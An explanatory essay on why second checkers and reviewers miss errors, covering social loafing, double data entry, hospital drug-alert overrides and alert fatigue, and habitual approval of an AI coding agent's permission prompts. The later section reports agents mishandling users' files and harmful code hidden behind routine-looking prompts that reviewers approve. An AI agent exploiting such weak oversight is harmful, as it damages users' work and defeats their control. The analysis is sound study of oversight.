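Even when two people cannot see each other's answers, each may work less hard because the other is there. Psychologists call this social loafing. Diligent people may do it too, since someone with other work to do can reasonably spend less time on a task that somebody else is also covering.

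*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested this with 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each had to order chemicals, change coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure, and compare them with what the system reported. All 144 diagnoses were correct, although participants had been told to expect occasional failures.

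In half of the experiment's conditions, participants were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only their performance as a team would count. A partition kept them from seeing each other's screens. Participants with a partner fully verified an average of 84.56 diagnoses, compared with 112.28 for those working alone. Verification rose slightly during the session among people working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner.

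The two partners verified an average of 125 diagnoses between them, not significantly more than the 112 verified by one person alone. Two people working independently, each as hard as the solo participants, would have covered about 137. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest advantage for teams, but an employer paying for two monitors would expect a much larger gain than this.

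Because the automation never failed, that experiment measured effort but not detection. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that measured both. People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the teams had an advantage over one person. This is encouraging because individual feedback costs less than adding a third monitor.

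The partner's reliability also affects how hard people work. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), earlier experiments found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and a poor partner could make people work harder. The risk of loafing is greatest when the partner, whether a colleague or a machine, is nearly always right.

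Makers may relax too, if they know that someone will check their work. The NRC draft dismisses this worry, on the grounds that the maker would have to become much more careless to cancel out the benefit of the checker. This is convincing for an independent checker who misses 10% of errors, because the maker's error rate would have to rise tenfold. It is less convincing for a highly dependent checker who misses 55%, because the organisation would be worse off if the maker's errors doubled.

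### Reading an entry over, or entering it again

In most payment systems, the checker reads what the maker typed and confirms it. With double data entry, the alternative, the second person types the details again from the original document without seeing the first entry, and software compares the two. If the entries differ, somebody goes back to the document.

A checker who reads over the first entry is primed by it. She sees $1,000,000 on the screen before she looks at the customer's instruction, if she looks at it at all, and can approve the amount with a click. With double entry, she has to enter the amount herself. This prevents her from approving it without any check, as long as the system hides the first entry so that she can't copy it.

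Having two people type the same data separately, with software comparing their entries, also leaves fewer errors. Suppose each person mistypes one entry in 100, independently of the other. Both will be wrong in about one entry in 10,000, and the software will catch most of those too, because two random slips rarely produce the same wrong number. The organisation has to pay for all the typing twice and resolve about 200 mismatches in every 10,000 entries. Most will take seconds to resolve, and the organisation can use them to measure how often each person makes mistakes.

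Double entry protects only against errors made in copying from the document to the screen. If the document is false, like the fake email about a supplier's account, two careful clerks will type the same wrong number and the software will report a match. An ambiguous handwritten figure, like the 3 in the tax return, can also mislead both clerks, as can a shared misunderstanding of the form.

Software also cannot compare two answers so neatly when the task is a judgement. Two doctors who independently decide whether to renew a prescription may disagree without either having made a slip, and a third person then has to choose between them. The disagreement is still useful because it identifies a case that deserves more attention, but it takes more work to resolve than a typing error.

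### When two checkers are better than one

Dependence and loafing can together cancel the whole benefit of a second checker. Suppose a checker working alone misses 20% of errors, and sharing the job with a second checker makes both less careful, so that each would miss 30%. If they work independently, 9% of errors get past both, less than half the original figure. With high dependence, the second checker misses 65% of the errors that got past the first, so 19.5% get past both, and the organisation pays twice the wages for almost no improvement. With complete dependence, 30% get past both, which is worse than having the first checker work alone.

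The figures are invented, but they show where a manager should look for improvement. The first priority is to make the second check independent of the likely error, which may mean calculating a dose separately or telephoning to confirm a change of bank account. The second person should record an answer before seeing the first person's. Each checker should also expect to hear how many errors they missed, so the organisation must record the two checks separately and trace errors it discovers later.

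All of this takes time, and nurses who have too little of it will go back to priming each other whatever the policy requires. A hospital could instead require fewer checks, and Zhao and colleagues recommend aiming the requirement at higher-risk situations. At 6.4 minutes each, double-checks on 1,000 doses take 107 hours. If the rule covered only the riskiest quarter of those doses, the same time would allow more than 25 minutes for each, which should be ample for a second nurse to read the prescription and calculate the dose herself. The hospital would lose the primed checks on the other doses. The evidence from Westbrook and colleagues suggests that this might not reduce protection much, although their interval is too wide to rule out a meaningful loss.

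## What do high override rates for hospital alerts mean?

Hospital prescribing software checks a doctor's order much as a second nurse checks a dose, but doctors override most of its warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts, such as the warning about taking lisinopril with spironolactone. It estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint, submitted to JMIR Human Factors in November 2025, and has not been peer reviewed.

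*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, found an override rate of 90% (85% to 95%). The two reviews pooled different sets of studies, so the later review's lower rate is not evidence that doctors have become more attentive. Almost all the variation between studies in the earlier review reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average may be a poor guide to any one hospital.

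An override rate of 80% or 90% would be alarming if most of the alerts were right. Findings on that vary widely across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, with the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

### How an order sets off an alert

Hospitals often buy their alert rules from a supplier. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's age, allergies, other drugs and kidney tests, and shows an alert if a rule matches. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders in a Seoul emergency department, or about one for every ten.

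Alert rules are usually simpler than the clinical decisions they check. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) studied Boston intensive care units where a dose alert appeared when an order was at least 5% above the supplier's maximum daily dose. The hospital had not adapted those maximums to intensive care, where doctors often have good reason to exceed them. An allergy rule can misfire when a patient once reacted to a tablet that combined paracetamol with an opioid and the software now warns about paracetamol alone. An interaction rule needs a screening interval, the period within which it treats two drugs as taken together. A fixed, broad interval produces false alarms, according to *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024), a study at the university hospitals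 in Leuven.

Alerts also differ in whether they interrupt the doctor. The Seoul system used passive alerts, lines of text that appeared before the doctor confirmed the order. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described pop-up windows that interrupted them while they were ordering drugs, opening a patient's chart or just opening the record system. Some came at a bad moment. One doctor would open a chart for a specific purpose and be asked to update the patient's resuscitation plan.

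A doctor can dismiss a false alarm from a soft stop with a click, but a hard stop can delay treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop for doctors who ordered the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together with warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect the antibiotic strengthens. The alert improved prescribing, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed the antibiotic immediately, and the trial ended early. The risk of such delays is a good reason to let doctors override most alerts, but a hospital that uses soft stops then depends on doctors to read them.

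### Two doctors with the same override rate

Suppose the software shows 1,000 alerts, of which 100 deserve action. A doctor who accepts exactly those 100 has an override rate of 90%. A second doctor, who accepts 100 alerts at random, has the same rate but will on average miss 90 of the alerts that deserve action. A third, who overrides every alert without reading it, has a rate of 100% and misses all 100.

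| How the doctor responds | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Alerts deserving action that the doctor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 100 that deserve action | 90% | 100% (900 of 900) | 0 |
| Accepts 100 at random | 90% | 90% (810 of 900) | 90 |
| Overrides all 1,000 | 100% | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 100 |

To learn more than the override rate shows, researchers usually check a sample of overrides against the patients' charts. This helps, but only to a degree. In the third column of the table, 90% of overrides are "appropriate" for both the doctor who chooses at random and the doctor who reads nothing, because 90% of the alerts were false alarms. A high share of appropriate overrides therefore strongly suggests that the alerts are poor, but it is only weak evidence that anybody read them.

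Researchers need a detection rate to find out whether doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones. To calculate it, they have to examine the alerts that doctors accepted as well as the ones they overrode.

### What reviewers found in the charts

In a study by Park and colleagues, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse wrote criteria for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, then reviewed 382 alerts against the patients' records. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. The doctors acted on 13 of these, a detection rate of 46%, and overrode the other 15.

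That is a poor result for a safety check, but it is much better than chance. The doctors accepted 27 of the 382 alerts, and 27 alerts picked at random would have included about two of the relevant ones. So these doctors match neither the first nor the second doctor in the table. In eight cases, both the alert and the doctor's response to it were wrong, which an override rate can't show.

The Seoul figures are rough. The sample contained only drugs with frequently overridden alerts, and it included nearly equal numbers of alerts that the computer logged as accepted (182) and as overridden (200). The reviewers' agreement was moderate on whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and only fair on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It tends to be low when almost every case falls into the same category, as here,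 so the reviewers may have agreed more often than these values suggest.

The study also found that the logs overstated how often doctors accepted alerts. In many of the "accepted" cases, the doctor had removed the order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides and found an override rate of 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in their earlier study, which used only the logs. The choice of drugs and a change of supplier may explain part of the gap. Still, hospitals that count acceptances from logs are probably including some orders that doctors removed and then prescribed again.

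In Boston, doctors and other prescribers overrode 1,418 of 1,525 high-dose alerts (93.0%). Wong and colleagues reviewed only these overrides. A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant independently judged each one against criteria that a group from several professions had drawn up from guidelines and experience, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers considered 1,259 of the overrides (88.8%) appropriate and 159 inappropriate.

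The researchers did not judge the 107 accepted alerts, but the detection rate can be no higher than 40%. Even if all 107 deserved action, prescribers heeded only 107 of the 266 alerts that did. An 88.8% rate of appropriate overrides is therefore compatible with prescribers dismissing most of the warnings that mattered.

Reviews of other alerts have produced very different results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. The reviewers were mostly pharmacists and physicians who used criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. They agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Shared criteria help reviewers to be consistent, but mistakes in the criteria can lead them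 to the same wrong judgement.

The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert don't settle what high override rates mean either. In the Boston study, prescribers gave a reason for 22.9% of overrides, and more than half of those reasons were "Will monitor". They may have chosen it because monitoring was a sensible plan or because it was the quickest option to select. A junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that nobody had explained how to respond, "so you just choose something that makes sense".

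### Poor alerts and missed dangers

Researchers have interpreted high override rates as evidence that the software is bad and as evidence that clinicians are missing real dangers. Alerts about the kidneys support both interpretations. Many drugs are unsafe or need a lower dose when the kidneys work poorly, so a warning can be valuable if it is based on the patient's condition.

*Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides in the inpatient setting*, on the American government's patient safety website, AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study of a hospital that had installed a commercial record system. Over a year, clinicians overrode all the kidney alerts studied, and reviewers found that nearly all of those alerts had been inappropriate. A careful doctor would have overridden almost as many, so the 100% rate alone doesn't show that the clinicians were inattentive.

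An older, in-house system gave the opposite result. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) describes a study by K. C. Nanji and colleagues of three years of alerts at a single hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000. Almost all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings that a drug was unsuitable for the patient's kidneys or age were inappropriate. Turning off the duplicate-drug alerts would have saved many clicks at little risk, while turning off the kidney alerts would have removed warnings that doctors needed.

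Outpatient doctors also seem to have missed real problems. They overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, and reviewers considered only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function.

Sometimes both readings apply to the same ward. All 262 of the Boston overrides for insulin infusions were appropriate, as were all 60 for heparin, so those alerts only interrupted the prescribers. But 25 of the 45 overrides for the antibiotic ceftazidime were inappropriate. In another 15 cases, across several drugs, prescribers overrode timely alerts on doses with apparent entry errors, such as an extra zero at the end. These are the clearest evidence of inattention in the study, because it takes little judgement to see that a dose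 is ten times too high.

### What happened to the patients

Few studies have followed patients after an override. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine). All five found more of these events after inappropriate overrides, but the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests.

Wong and colleagues found 11 possible or definite adverse events, none of them fatal. Among orders where the patient received the drug, they reported 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides (one event in 20 orders) and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones (ten events in 791 orders). They reported the difference as highly significant, but if the 11 events had been spread at random across the 811 orders, at least one would have fallen in the smaller group about a quarter of the time.

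Staff gave the drug after 62.9% of the appropriate overrides but only 12.6% of the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the bad orders later. If so, inappropriate overrides did little harm in these units because other people also checked the orders, and they would be more dangerous in a clinic without those checks.

A companion study in the same hospital's intensive care units covered other kinds of alert and found that the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. It had more events (56), but reviewers were sure in only four cases that the drug was the cause. Very ill patients may also be harder to prescribe for and more likely to develop symptoms that look like a drug reaction. The researchers adjusted for an organ failure score, which deals with some of this problem but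 probably not all.

Serious harm appears to be rare compared with the number of overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and harmless. The researchers identified seven adverse events, which were more likely after a mistaken override. A low rate of harm can still matter when a hospital produces tens of thousands of alerts, but it makes the effect of any single improvement hard to measure.

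### What counts as alert fatigue

Hospitals and researchers commonly blame overrides on alert fatigue, the idea that too many pointless alerts lead clinicians to ignore useful ones as well. Ancker and colleagues linked repeated alerts to lower acceptance. But a high override rate doesn't establish fatigue, for the reasons in the table, and researchers have rarely said what evidence would.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for definitions of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated how to measure it, and that review used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than the fatigue itself. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

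The choice of definition affects what a hospital should do. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians override all types of alert at similar rates, they may have stopped distinguishing between them, and fewer, more specific alerts could help. If the rates differ by type, clinicians may be misjudging one kind of danger, and explaining its severity more clearly could help more.

Poly and colleagues' table shows both patterns. At one medical centre, doctors overrode 95.6% of interaction alerts and 96% of those for major interactions, so a higher severity rating made no difference. This is consistent with fatigue, although it could also mean that the supplier's "major" label didn't reflect real danger. In the companion study from Boston, by contrast, prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older people. Reviewers found 87.5% of the kidney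 overrides appropriate, compared with 14.3% of the few overrides for older patients. The prescribers were evidently still telling useful alerts from useless ones.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. This is better than counting overrides because it measures whether behaviour has got worse, but it works less well when most alerts are false alarms. If a doctor in the invented example went from judging all 1,000 alerts correctly to overriding every one unread, the rate of appropriate responses would fall only from 100% to 90% overall, but from 100% to zero among the 100 alerts that deserved action. A hospital could detect fatigue better by tracking responses to those 100, though somebody would first have to identify them.

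Doctors use the word "fatigue" for several experiences. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed didn't notice alerts at all, while others recognised them by their colour or layout and dismissed them quickly, which one compared to "whack-a-mole". Others were tired because they read the alerts and found them hard to interpret. Many of those who dismissed alerts quickly didn't feel fatigued, and some said that an alert they had quickly overridden had still made them think. An override log would record all these doctors in the same way.

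### Do alerts improve care anyway?

An alert system that doctors often override might still be worth having if it changes a few important decisions. The best evidence comes from controlled trials, which compare patients whose doctors have the system with patients whose doctors don't.

On average, clinical decision support software changes what doctors do. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In a typical trial, the share rose from about 39% to 45%, so more than half of patients still did not receive that care. The improvement for prescribing alone was 4.4 points.

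The trials included reminders to vaccinate patients or order tests as well as warnings about dangerous drugs, so the average reflects decision support in general more than warnings. Results also varied widely between trials. A quarter reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation.

Health benefits were much smaller. In the 30 trials that reported the share of patients reaching a clinical goal, such as controlled blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found a similar gap in eight studies of interaction alerts with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.01 to 4.27) but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were meant to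 prevent (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were rare in both groups and did not differ significantly.

That last interval is consistent with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of an adverse interaction to a 34% increase. So nobody has yet demonstrated that interaction alerts benefit patients much, but the studies don't show that the alerts are useless either. Later checks, which seem to have protected patients in Boston, may partly explain the lack of demonstrated benefit. If a pharmacist would have stopped a dangerous order anyway, an alert that stops it sooner improves the prescribing figures but doesn't change the number of injuries.

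*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports more favourable results. Of its 69 studies, 58 found better prescribing. But most compared a hospital before and after a change, and few of these allowed for seasonal differences. Only eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement. Interaction alerts did worse than most other types, helping in five of ten studies. One of the successes was a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues in the Netherlands, in which interaction alerts reduced the prescribing of high-risk combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. So a hospital can't assume that its alerts help patients, although some alerts do.

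### Removing and ranking alerts

If most alerts are false alarms, the obvious remedy is to remove the false ones. Doctors may then pay more attention to the rest, but the share of alerts they accept will rise even if they don't, so a higher share doesn't show that attention has improved.

Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 matter. The doctor acts on 50 of those 100 and overrides the other 950 alerts, a rate of 95%. If the hospital removes 800 false alarms and the doctor's behaviour doesn't change, the override rate falls to 75% (150 of the remaining 200), but the doctor still misses 50 alerts that matter. Having 800 fewer interruptions is useful, but patients are no safer unless the doctor uses the time saved to read the remaining alerts.

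Reports of successful reductions seldom include enough information to tell these effects apart. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the share that were significant would have risen from 8% to about a third, which alone should have raised acceptance. The paper gives no figures for harm before and after the redesign.

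A Boston hospital had the reverse experience. It had spent years tailoring its own software before it moved to a commercial system in 2015. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found about five times as many alerts after the change, and higher override rates for some types of alert. The new system also showed alerts when doctors signed an order instead of when they first entered it, so the number of alerts may not be the only cause of the higher override rates.

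Filtering alerts also doesn't guarantee that doctors will heed the rest. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even after hospitals had significantly reduced the number of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices, linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849, about twice the share in O'Sullivan and colleagues' pooled estimate. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often and found 31.8% inappropriate. Some of these left patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. When there are fewer false alarms, each override is more likely to be a mistake.

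Of the 122 trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, only 17 tested systems designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind. Those systems did 1.7 points better than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −3.5 to 6.8). Two other features were more clearly associated with better results. Systems that made doctors acknowledge the advice and record a reason for not following it did 4.8 points better than systems that didn't, and systems that let doctors carry out the recommended action from the alert itself did 4.4 points better. These are comparisons between different trials, so other differences between the systems may be responsible, but they suggest that hospitals should make following an alert as easy as overriding it.

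If doctors had to give a reason for every override, they would have extra work on hundreds of false alarms and would soon pick the first reason on the list. A hospital can instead rank its alerts and require reasons only for those that warn of serious danger. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, reports that ranked alerts, required reasons for severe ones, and machine learning that hides alerts doctors habitually dismiss have all proved feasible at single hospitals. Software that learns from overrides will hide false alarms, but unless somebody checks the charts first, it will also hide good warnings that doctors habitually ignore.

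In the Boston charts, continuous infusions accounted for 429 of the 1,418 overridden dose alerts, and reviewers found only three of those 429 overrides inappropriate. Removing these alerts would have spared prescribers almost a third of the overridden warnings, but they would have missed three that deserved attention. For the remaining drugs, Wong and colleagues point to a hospital where two physicians set a pair of limits for each of the 100 most commonly prescribed medicines. The lower limit was the highest single dose a doctor would reasonably prescribe, and anything above it would produce a warning. The upper limit was the highest dose allowable in any circumstances, so the software could block an order with an extra zero but let the doctor decide whether to prescribe a dose that was merely unusual.

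## When do reviewers begin approving by default?

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or refuse one clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before it acts, so the user is the reviewer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, in which a research vendor hired professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

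Of the testers, 143 refused the command, which is a detection rate of 13.6% (roughly 12% to 16% allowing for sampling error). Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and the drop may not be entirely due to fatigue. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be more likely to meet the dangerous command late. That could produce some of the drop even if answering 50 prompts had no effect on anyone. Anthropic's article also doesn't give the number of testers in each group.

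Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early in the session approved it. If nobody had got worse during the session, the detection rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk and may not have cared what an agent deleted in a test environment, so the study may understate how carefully people review commands on real projects. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated checker, which stopped far more of the same commands.

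### What users approve on real projects

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts on real projects. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%, though the two figures may cover different users and periods.

Like a high override rate, an approval rate of 97% isn't alarming in itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users may refuse many of the other 3% only because they are unnecessary or not what they wanted, and the rate doesn't show whether users refuse the dangerous ones.

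Claude Code also asks users to approve plans before it starts work, and they reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes the contrast with permission prompts as a sign that people approve commands out of habit. The rejections show that users are willing to refuse, but plans probably give them more to object to. A user can dislike a plan simply because she wanted something else, and reviewing it doesn't interrupt work in progress, as a permission prompt often does.

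Many users have turned the prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a review of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

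Experienced users approve by default more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

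This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more guidance. An interruption can also come too late, after a command has already run.

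*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated automatic approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving rather than more trust. These explanations call for different remedies, but they can't be told apart by the approval rate alone.

### Overload and repetition

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue that people often combine. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. A hospital should send fewer useless alerts if the first explanation is right, but changing an alert's appearance might be enough if the second is.

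The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The results for reminders are clearer because so few drug alerts were accepted.

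Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit (rate ratio 0.70, confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Separately, acceptance fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

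Clinicians who saw more patients over the year were no less likely to accept reminders. This is useful evidence against blaming total workload for ignored reminders, but the annual number of visits is a crude measure because it doesn't show whether a clinician was running late when she ignored a reminder.

Ancker and colleagues also found no general decline in responses after a new reminder came into use, though they could follow only six new reminders for long enough. Responses to one peaked early and then fell, but it was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier randomised study that they cite, however, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. So people sometimes become less responsive to the same alert over time.

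The New York study could not establish whether the clinicians were wrong to ignore more reminders. Once they had turned down a reminder for a patient, they turned down 87.9% of its repeats, which would be sensible if the patient had refused the vaccine. The data were also observational, so clinicians with more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients and more urgent things to do. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple theory of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

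Two studies they cite add some support to the idea that a high volume of alerts or messages does harm. In a review of patients' charts, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. In a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, the odds of remembering a message's content were 41% lower for each additional message per week. The trial tested memory rather than approval. It also randomised the delivery method but not the number of messages each person received, so something other than volume may explain the link.

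### Warnings that look familiar

Habituation is the loss of response to a familiar, repeated signal, and some early evidence of it came from computer security. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises three of the studies. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accepted consent requests without working through them when the requests resembled familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

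Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that a reviewer can approve by default from the first case if it looks like something she has accepted many times elsewhere. This may help explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, since many had probably spent years clicking through similar boxes. Akhawe and Felt's result is more hopeful because it means people don't ignore every kind of warning.

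Another problem with an AI agent's prompts is that reading them may not help. The review of agent incidents found 31 cases in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a routine instruction to run a setup script that contained the harmful code. The user would have no reason to refuse unless she opened the script, and she could hardly do that for hundreds of prompts a day.

### When bad cases are rare

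People are also more likely to miss something they seldom find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with driving hazards, X-rayed baggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

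Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, as it is in ordinary screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a hospital slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into its breast screening over nine months, raising the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in screening, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

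The setting changed along with the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, but they found more cancers. A session devoted to 100 test images may still encourage concentration more than a normal working day does. The hospital could not remove this difference by running the high-prevalence test during normal work, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

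A reviewer can miss more rare cases without becoming any worse at recognising them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, treats the evidence against each case as a score. Bad cases score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a cut-off above which to refuse. In the standard version, both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the distance between their averages, *d*, measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. If *p* is the base rate, and a wrong refusal is as costly as a missed bad case, the cut-off that minimises mistakes is:

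*d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

The formula gives the cut-off as a distance from the average score of a sound case. As bad cases become rarer, the second term grows, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before refusing. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a *d* of 2.

| Base rate | Best cut-off | Detection rate | Sound cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
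| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

At a base rate of 1%, this reviewer makes about 95 mistakes in 10,000 cases, compared with 100 for someone who approves everything unread. Careful examination becomes worthwhile only when a miss does much more harm than a wrong refusal. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the best cut-off at this base rate returns to 1.0 and the detection rate to 84%, but the reviewer then refuses 16% of sound cases, which few banks or hospitals would accept.

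In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, by 1.80 standard deviations (confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell images with a target from those without didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

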